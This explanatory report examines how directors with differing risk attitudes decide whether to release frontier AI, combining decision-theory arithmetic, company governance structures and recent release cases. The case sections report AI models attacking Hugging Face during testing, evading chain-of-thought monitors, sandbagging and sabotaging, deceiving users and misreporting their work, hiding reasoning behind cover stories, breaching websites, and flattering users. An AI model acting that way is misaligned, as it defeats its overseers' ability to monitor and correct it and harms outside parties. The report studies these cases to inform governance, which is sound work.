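# How boards and executives with different risk tolerances decide whether to release powerful AI

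## What are people disagreeing about when they disagree over a risky AI release?

A company that has trained a new AI model must decide whether to release it to the public, restrict it to selected users, delay it, or withhold it. A small group of executives and directors usually makes this release decision. With most software, the worst that can follow is lost money or an embarrassing recall. The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, raise larger worries, including help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. Members of the group may hold very different views about how much of that risk to accept. Many of the people who could be harmed are outsiders, with no say in the decision.

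Two directors may read the same test results for a finished model, then vote differently on whether to release or hold it. Their risk estimates may differ, meaning they disagree about how probable a given harm is. They may agree on the probability but put different values on the gains and harms. They may differ in risk attitude, which is how strongly a person weighs bad outcomes against good ones once probabilities and values are settled. Or they may disagree about whose gains and harms should count.

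Any one of these is enough to change a vote, as some arithmetic shows. The standard way to combine probabilities and values is expected utility, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose a release is worth +100 if all goes well and −10,000 if it leads to a catastrophe, while holding is worth 0. The units are arbitrary, but the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as the success is good. A director who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% gets an expected utility of 0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × 10,000 = 49.5 for releasing. This is higher than the 0 for holding, so she votes to release.

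A colleague who shares her values but puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% gets −102 and votes to hold. A second accepts her 0.5% but thinks the catastrophe would be three times as bad, and gets −50.5. A third thinks only the 40 points of gain that reach the public should count, not the 60 that are profit for the company and its investors, and gets −10.2. A fourth agrees with her on every number but still votes to hold, because he gives the catastrophe more weight than its probability alone would. More safety testing might change the mind of the colleague who said 2%, but it would do little to change the others' minds.

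In public debate, people seem to disagree mainly because they estimate the risks differently. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break arguments from Lex Fridman's interview podcast into premises, and then compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In roughly 7,500 pairs of clashing arguments, beliefs about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the root disagreements, forecasts 25.7%, claims about present facts 19.0%, and values 11.1%. Two of the guests, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether the world could recover from a failure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts,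 puts Yampolskiy's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99% and LeCun's at effectively zero. Estimates that far apart are enough to explain opposite votes on a release, even between people with the same tolerance for risk.

Still, a podcast argument about AI in general differs from a board vote on one model. The classification that Koçak and colleagues use (facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and evaluations) also has no category for risk attitude, so a speaker who was simply more cautious would be counted under evaluations, if anywhere. People who work together and share test results and a working culture probably differ less in their estimates than LeCun and Yampolskiy do, so other differences, including risk attitude, could account for more of their disagreement.

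### Risk attitude as a separate ingredient

Attitude is the least familiar of the four sources, but it may be separate from the other three. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a philosophy paper, gives a medical example. A patient can choose a treatment that is certain to shorten their life by two years, or one that has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise does not shorten it at all. Every year is worth the same to the patient. The second treatment has the smaller expected loss, 1.8 years rather than 2, but refusing it still seems sensible. A growing number of decision theorists accept that both choices are rational. If they are right, probabilities and values together do not determine what to do.

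The philosopher Lara Buchak has the best-known theory of this kind, risk-weighted expected utility. It adds a risk function, r, through which a person can give extra weight to worse or better outcomes. For an option with two possible outcomes the formula is:

value of the option = worst value + r(probability of the better outcome) × (better value − worst value)

The formula starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by r(q), where q is the chance of getting that improvement. The function r never decreases as q rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(q) = q, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², an improvement with an 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.64, and the person is risk-avoidant. If r(q) is the square root of q, the weight rises to about 0.89, and the person is risk-inclined. With more than two outcomes, the formula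 repeats this step for each improvement from the worst outcome to the best.

*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) shows how much attitudes to risk can matter, using the example of a man choosing between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and the job has 4. With the risk function r(q) = q², the start-up's value falls to 3.10, and with the square root it rises to 4.88. The man's beliefs about the start-up and what he wants from life are the same in all three calculations.

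The orthodox reply is that caution is part of how a person values outcomes. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last will turn down fair bets on money, with no need for a risk function. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, distinguishes this kind of risk aversion, which comes from how a person values different amounts of a good, from risk avoidance in Buchak's sense, which comes from the shape of the risk function r. The usual evidence that values are not enough is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so no set of values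 for the prizes can make both preferences maximize expected utility. A risk-avoidant r can accommodate both. Defenders of the orthodox view answer that the prizes need a fuller description, since winning nothing after turning down a sure million also brings regret. The dispute is unresolved, and it matters for release decisions because whether a director's caution counts as part of her values or as her attitude to risk depends partly on which theory one uses.

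### Risk tolerance and risk appetite

People in a boardroom are more likely to talk about risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of a stated harm that a person accepts in return for a stated gain. Tolerance depends on a person's values as well as her attitude to risk, so two directors can have the same tolerance for different reasons.

Companies also write a "risk appetite" into policy, which is a looser concept. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), guidance for a US body sponsored by accounting and finance associations, defines it as the amount of risk, "on a broad level", that an organization will accept in pursuit of value. *Risk Appetite*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, uses almost the same wording. Management usually drafts the policy and the board reviews it. Much of the language is qualitative. For example, one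 university in the guidance has a very low appetite for risks to its research reputation and a moderate one for risks to its teaching. Tolerances then apply the appetite to particular objectives, sometimes with numbers. One sample statement allows no more than a 25% chance that an investment will lose over half of the existing capital.

That last statement specifies a harm and a maximum probability, so a director could check a proposal against it. A director couldn't do that with "low appetite for catastrophic risk", which a board could adopt unanimously even if its members' tolerances differed by a factor of twenty.

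AI companies mostly describe the risk they will accept with adjectives rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework ruled out "severe harm" without defining it and let the company decide what risk was "acceptable". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, companies often leave their risk tolerances implicit in their policies and practices, and their safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical thresholds for risk.

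Older industries have numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and a British nuclear limit of one in 10,000 per plant-year, above which a risk of death is unacceptable. Frontier AI companies mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds can determine when a company must add protections, but not how large a remaining chance of disaster is too large, so each director has to decide that privately.

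### Five directors with the same facts and values

An example shows the effect of risk attitude alone. A board's five directors face the same choice as before. Releasing the AI yields +100 if there is no catastrophe and −10,000 if there is one, and the probability of catastrophe is p. Holding it back yields 0. The directors all accept these values, agree on whose gains and harms the values include, and accept whatever figure the safety team gives for p. They differ only in their risk functions, which have the form r(q) = q^k, with k equal to 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10.

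For each of them the value of releasing is −10,000 + (1 − p)^k × 10,100, since 1 − p is the probability of the better outcome and 10,100 is the distance from catastrophe to success. Releasing beats holding when this exceeds 0, which means when (1 − p)^k is greater than 10,000/10,100, or about 0.9901. Solving for p gives each director's tolerance:

highest acceptable p = 1 − (10,000/10,100)^(1/k)

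| k | Risk attitude | Risk tolerance | Value of releasing if p = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | risk-inclined | about 1.97% | +84.8 |
| 1 | neutral (expected utility) | about 0.99% | +69.7 |
| 2 | risk-avoidant | about 0.50% | +39.5 |
| 5 | risk-avoidant | about 0.20% | −50.6 |
| 10 | risk-avoidant | about 0.10% | −198.9 |

At a risk estimate of 0.3%, three directors want to release and two want to hold, and no fact they could look up would make them agree.

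When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to 1 − kp, so a director with k = 10 votes almost exactly like an expected-utility maximizer who thinks the catastrophe is ten times as likely. Similarly, a director with k = 5 votes like a risk-neutral colleague who values the catastrophe at about −50,200 instead of −10,000. Nobody could tell from the vote alone whether a cautious director thinks the catastrophe is likelier, thinks it would be worse, or is more averse to risk. The chair would have to ask the director, who might not be sure either.

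According to Mogensen, Buchak has suggested that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible consequences as about the better half is near the outer limit of reasonable caution. That makes r(0.5) equal to 1/6. For a function of the form q^k, k is then roughly 2.6, and the tolerance in this example is about 0.38%. The two most cautious directors, with k = 5 and k = 10, are well beyond that limit. But this conclusion depends on the power form, which is used to keep the algebra simple. If the risk function were steep near certainty and mild in the middle, a director could stay within Buchak's limit and still refuse a 0.2% chance of catastrophe.

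### Why AI releases are hard cases

The example gives the board a precise p, which no real board has. To sort these five directors, the safety team would have to tell 0.2% from 0.5%, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain why that isn't yet possible. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can list the ways a system might fail, give each component failure a probability and combine them into an estimate for the whole system. But a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings, so nobody can list in advance every way it might fail. Ziosi and colleagues add that for some harms, including loss of control, there are no relevant historical data.

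*Dark Speculation* (2025) also distinguishes events that people can name but can't assign a probability to from events that nobody has thought of yet. Expected utility and Buchak's theory both require probabilities, so neither deals with such events directly. In practice, a safety team might give a range of probabilities, say 0.1% to 2%, which almost exactly covers the tolerances of all five directors. Bold directors can then cite the low end and cautious directors the high end, so their difference in attitude toward risk sounds like a dispute over evidence.

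Some releases are also irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers models whose weights, the learned numbers that make them work, are published for anyone to download. A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot take back weights that people have already copied. It also cannot monitor how people use those copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. Tse and colleagues conclude that such releases need a more conservative trigger for concern than models kept on a company's own servers, where the provider can still monitor use and roll out a fix. The one-off choice in the example leaves out this irreversibility. A board that holds today can still release next month with better evidence. That option has value, though waiting delays the model's benefits.

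Directors may also disagree about whether to count harm to people outside the company and its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that harm may occur in countries other than the one where a system was built, and that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. In American aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, a federal regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not the individual companies. Some philosophers argue that people who choose for others should be cautious by default, but a director has to decide who counts before she can apply that default. Suppose that only a tenth of the catastrophe, −1,000 of the −10,000, would fall on the company and its customers, and that the neutral director counts only that part. Her tolerance rises from 0.99% to about 9.1%, more than four times that of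 the boldest director in the table, even though her attitude to risk hasn't changed.

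## Who decides whether a frontier AI model is released, and how have recent disputes ended?

The five directors in the example vote on whether to release a model. Under the rules of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names decides instead. A group of staff advises first, and a committee of directors can stop a release. Executives also make most of these decisions at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, though different people could overrule them.

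### OpenAI's chain of authority

The procedure comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI began rewriting the document in August 2026 but still used this version to judge that September's release. The framework sets requirements for two levels of capability. A model with High capability could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability could create an unprecedented danger. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

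The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and the plans for safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose further safeguards. The chief executive or a designated deputy then decides, including whether to accept any remaining risk. If the advisers disagree, the chair decides what the group recommends, without needing a vote. The company's leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve for a year at a time. Leadership can also act without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

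A cautious adviser can therefore record an objection but can't delay a release. And because the leadership picks the advisers, it may unintentionally choose people whose risk tolerance is close to its own.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, is above the executives. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has controlled a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the restructuring together, and OpenAI made commitments so that it could proceed. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's terms. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the enterprise and can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within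 the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a board member.

Reports differ on whether the committee must approve each release or can only stop one. Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024) describes an authority to delay launches until safety concerns are addressed. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, describes a four-member committee that can halt any model it considers unsafe. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the company's actions. The best evidence is the Delaware terms, which describe a power to halt. The *Preparedness Framework* is consistent with this, since it leaves the final decision to executives unless the board reverses it. A release can therefore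 go ahead without the committee's approval, unless the committee chooses to halt it.

That difference matters when the committee is divided. Suppose four members split two to two and the committee needs a majority to act. Because the committee has to act to stop a release, the tie would let the model through, whereas it would block the model if every release required the committee's approval. Neither the Delaware announcement nor the framework gives the committee's actual voting rule.

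A board's formal power is also weaker if employees and investors won't go along with its decisions. In November 2023 an earlier OpenAI board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that investors pressed for his return, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days with a new board. One source traced the dispute to a split between supporters of commercialization and supporters of the nonprofit mission, though it was not about a particular release. A committee that halted the release of a valuable model could face similar pressure.

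### Which interests directors may weigh

On safety and security questions, the Delaware terms require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests. On other questions, they follow the ordinary law for public benefit corporations and balance those interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people affected by its actions.

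A rule like this can change a vote without changing anyone's attitude to risk. Suppose all five directors had to leave out profit and count only the public's 40 points of gain, as one colleague did in the earlier arithmetic. Releasing would then beat holding only when (1 − p)^k was greater than 10,000/10,040, and each director's tolerance would fall by about 60%.

| k | Tolerance, counting all 100 points | Tolerance, counting only the public's 40 | Vote at p = 0.3% |
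|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1.97% | about 0.80% | release either way |
| 1 | about 0.99% | about 0.40% | release either way |
| 2 | about 0.50% | about 0.20% | changes from release to hold |
| 5 | about 0.20% | about 0.08% | hold either way |
| 10 | about 0.10% | about 0.04% | hold either way |

At a risk estimate of 0.3%, the director with k = 2 changes sides, and the board's three-to-two majority shifts from releasing the model to holding it.

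In practice, the rule leaves a lot of room for argument. A director could reason that revenue pays for safety research, and so count profit as serving the mission. Outsiders would have trouble proving that a director had thought about the share price. The rule also doesn't set a risk tolerance. The mission covers both the benefits and the harms of AI, so directors still have to decide how much harm to risk for the benefits.

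### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance profit against other interests, which is a weaker duty than having to ignore profit on safety questions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds, much as OpenAI's framework does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes version 2.2 of the policy in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In that version, safeguards were meant to reduce risk "to acceptable levels", and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities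 outgrew the company's ability to control them. It reasoned that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

Two other groups have power over Anthropic's executives. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold a single share, through their own company, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's filing to go public. The trust influences any one release indirectly, by choosing most of the directors who supervise the executives. The founders' share makes it harder for outside investors to force or prevent a release.

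Meta and Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, are ordinary for-profit corporations. Their directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and can weigh harm to the public mainly as it affects the company's long-term interests. In the policies that METR compared, Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An internal governance body then judges whether the safeguards are good enough for general release. Meta considers whether a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios on its list. It committed to stopping development if a model reached the critical level and no safeguard could reduce the risk. Senior managers at Meta make that judgment, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

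None of the thresholds that METR quotes from these three companies is a probability of harm. The policies assign decisions to people or bodies but don't specify how those people should vote if they disagree.

### A duty to judge risk acceptable

European rules come closer to requiring companies to state their risk tolerance. Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must determine whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1, as quoted by METR, calls for measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Companies must define the tiers by what a model can do, and can choose whether to add estimates of risk.

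OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 partly to meet the code, shows how a company can respond to this duty without publishing a tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It estimates the probability of such harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. But it sets no maximum acceptable probability, requiring only that the remaining risk fall within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin.

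The board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees this process for EU purposes. OpenAI therefore has three boards with some responsibility for release risk (at the Foundation, the main company and the Irish subsidiary), and they could have different tolerances for risk.

### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained its decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter. It chose to release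 the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI did not name the testers or the people who decided to launch anyway. It promised to treat behavioral problems as grounds for blocking future launches, even when the evidence was qualitative.

The stakes were far lower than in the five-director example, and OpenAI could undo the release. But the testers had only an impression, while the case for launching rested on figures, and that disadvantage could recur in more dangerous cases. A company that acts only on measured evidence will tend to release a model whenever nobody has yet developed the right test.

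### Mythos Preview

Anthropic was more cautious a year later with Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. In April 2026 it gave only approved organizations access to the Preview version. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, describes this as a limit on safety grounds. In June the company released what Axios calls a safer version. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it.

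A restricted release gives a divided group a middle option, though it may only postpone the disagreement. Defenders of important systems get some of the benefit early, and fewer potential attackers can reach the model. Neither Kobie nor Axios identifies anyone at Anthropic who wanted a wider or narrower release, or reports whether the board discussed it. So the public can't tell whether Anthropic's restricted release was a compromise or what everyone wanted from the start.

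### Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's decision on its Astra model left a fuller public record. It came after models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, in July 2026. Astra had no part in the attack. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

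On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It based this on expert assessments and internal tests run over the previous few days. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration it would delay the release.

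OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. This builds some caution into the estimate of capability, before anyone decides how much risk to accept.

On August 18, OpenAI published another announcement. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* and had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. OpenAI had also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite 11 days after saying that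 Astra might already have reached it.

That same month, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups.

By September 1, OpenAI was sure about the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test on 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it wrote a web page that could take over a computer when a hardened browser opened the page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

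OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In tests of whether it could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

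None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe, so a director could not compare them with a tolerance of 0.2% or 2%. A model that fails to refuse 8.5% of requests might do no harm if other safeguards catch what gets through, or a great deal of harm if determined attackers can keep trying. People at OpenAI had to use their judgment to conclude from such results that the remaining risk was low enough, and a more cautious group could have seen the same results and waited.

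The rating also revealed a gap in OpenAI's European paperwork. Measure 4.1 requires at least one cyber tier that the model has not reached, but the top cyber tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold. Unless OpenAI has since added a higher tier, Astra has already reached the top one.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a few weeks later than planned. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. It declined to name the organizations. Forlini adds that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The duty to weigh only the mission is therefore awkward to apply, because giving defenders access both serves the mission and brings in customers.

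OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI watches for misbehavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that some outside experts also warned that a method OpenAI had used to make Astra more efficient could make future AI agents harder to monitor.

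OpenAI replied in effect that most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which researchers had asked for evasion, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company and its critics mostly agreed on the facts but seem to have differed over how much to worry about a bad trend that had not yet caused harm. The experts' warning was largely about later systems, so some of them might not have voted to hold this one back.

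In both September announcements, OpenAI attributes the decision to "we" and doesn't disclose what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether any adviser dissented, or whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the release. Under the framework, the decision was up to Altman or someone he designated.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kobie, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and failed to tell people about things it had or hadn't done.

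Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and keeping it from giving up lazily when it runs into difficulty. On Jain's account, OpenAI had to choose a balance between the two, and it has not published that balance.

OpenAI released GPT-6 with a known weakness in monitoring, so it evidently doesn't require a model to be free of warning signs. Two differences may explain why it withheld GPT-6.1. Researchers had mostly told GPT-6 to evade its monitors, whereas the complaint about GPT-6.1 concerned how it went about its tasks. The gain from releasing GPT-6.1 was also probably smaller, because customers already had a similar model. In the five-director example, if the gain from a release falls from 100 to 20, the neutral director's tolerance falls from 0.99% to 0.20%. A group could therefore release the first model and withhold the update without any change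 in its attitudes. The smaller gain is only a possible explanation, and the reasons OpenAI gave were about the model's behavior.

The timing may also have mattered, because another failure would have been more embarrassing in late September than in early summer. Kobie places the cancellation amid a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and several US government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Neither Ray nor Kobie reports who made the decision or whether anyone argued for releasing the model with limits.

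On the same day, OpenAI proposed making some of these judgments earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the kind of evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI accepts that AI developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

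### Staff who doubt that the next models can be released

On November 24, Axios reported the widest disagreement so far in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models were difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

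The worried employees disagree with one another. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These disagreements are partly about whether safety methods can catch up. Staff who fear that executives will choose profits over safety are objecting to whose gains executives consider. Several employees also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, which suggests that employees and executives estimate the dangers differently.

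It's hard to know how much weight to give this account, because the sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't give the share of staff who hold these views or publish the test results behind them. Two dozen people may not be typical of two large companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. However, part of their account fits what OpenAI had already published about Astra's ability to evade its monitors.

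OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since it happened during OpenAI's own testing. If the directors in the example held such a model back but let staff keep using it, some of the risk would remain, so the value of holding would no longer be 0.

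Employees have no vote on whether a model is released. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's staff can report suspected violations and request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Their informal power is greater, as the old board learned in 2023, but most of them used it to back Altman. Fan and Nguyen note that the employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast for safety.

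### A critic on the committee

The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, who has published doubts about the AI industry, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Until 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he has since evaluated frontier models for the US government. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that he joined it. In his government job he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

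Christiano has written publicly that the industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In September, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough. Christiano could agree with that, since OpenAI was judging one model rather than the direction of the whole industry. But a committee member with his view of the industry is likely to apply a stricter standard than the executives whose decisions he reviews.

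His standard may be stricter because he thinks the risk is higher, not because he tolerates less of it. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. That figure covers the whole development of AI, not a single release. But it is more than ten times what the boldest director in the example would tolerate, and someone who believed it could find the risk unacceptable without being especially risk-averse.

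Committee members may also disagree about which harms to focus on. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview that UNB carried, that "we're not just talking about existential threats", and the committee's work also covers chatbots' effects on users' mental health. The Foundation presents Christiano's independence as an advantage and wants board members who will challenge prevailing assumptions. He can question executives and try to persuade the other members, but the committee's voting rule isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether he could stop a release without their support.

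## Does group discussion make people take more risk or less?

A committee member who can't outvote the others on a release can still try to persuade them. Discussion leads some groups to take more risk and others less, depending largely on how much risk the members favored beforehand. Psychologists have tested this effect since 1961, and economists have run similar tests with real money.

### The choice-dilemma experiments

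In his MIT master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner (1961) compared the risks people accept alone with those they accept in a group. Many people at the time assumed that committees were timid. His subjects answered a questionnaire of 12 short stories, each about a person choosing between a safe option and a risky one. In one story, an engineer can keep a secure job or take a better-paid one at a new company that may fail, much like the choice in Buchak's example.

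Subjects gave the lowest chance of success at which the engineer should take the new job: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10. They could also advise against taking it whatever the odds, which counted as 10. A lower score meant accepting more risk. After everyone had answered alone, small groups discussed each story and agreed on a joint answer. Stoner compared that answer with the average of the members' earlier ones. For example, if six people answer 3, 5, 5, 5, 7 and 9, which averages about 5.7, and then agree on 5, the group has moved toward risk. Stoner's groups moved toward risk on most of the stories, and psychologists came to call the effect the risky shift.

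The questionnaire measures something close to risk tolerance, since a subject who answers 7 in 10 will accept up to a 3-in-10 chance of failure. But it doesn't separate risk attitude from values. A subject who accepts lower odds of success after the discussion may have become less cautious, or may have decided that the new job is worth more.

Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem repeated the experiment in 1962, and again the groups were bolder than the average of their members. The choices were still imaginary, so the same team turned to real stakes. *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups* (Bem, Kogan and Wallach, 1963) reports that male college students who won or lost money according to how well they solved problems took more risk after discussing the decision and reaching agreement. *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences* (Bem, Kogan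 and Wallach, 1963) added the threat of physical pain to the loss of money, and the groups still moved toward risk. When the subjects later decided in private, they remained bolder than at the start, so they weren't just going along with the group.

A few stories produced the opposite result. Groups discussing whether an engaged couple who disagreed sharply should marry tended to demand better odds than their members had demanded alone. Researchers later wrote other stories that reliably made groups more cautious, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that groups simply like risk.

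Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni offered a broader account in 1969. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, they had 140 male secondary school students discuss Charles de Gaulle and Americans, topics that didn't involve a gamble. The students already tended to like de Gaulle and dislike Americans, and discussion strengthened both opinions. Moscovici and Zavalloni used the term group polarization for this effect, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction its members already lean. In their account, the risky shift occurs when members lean toward risk.

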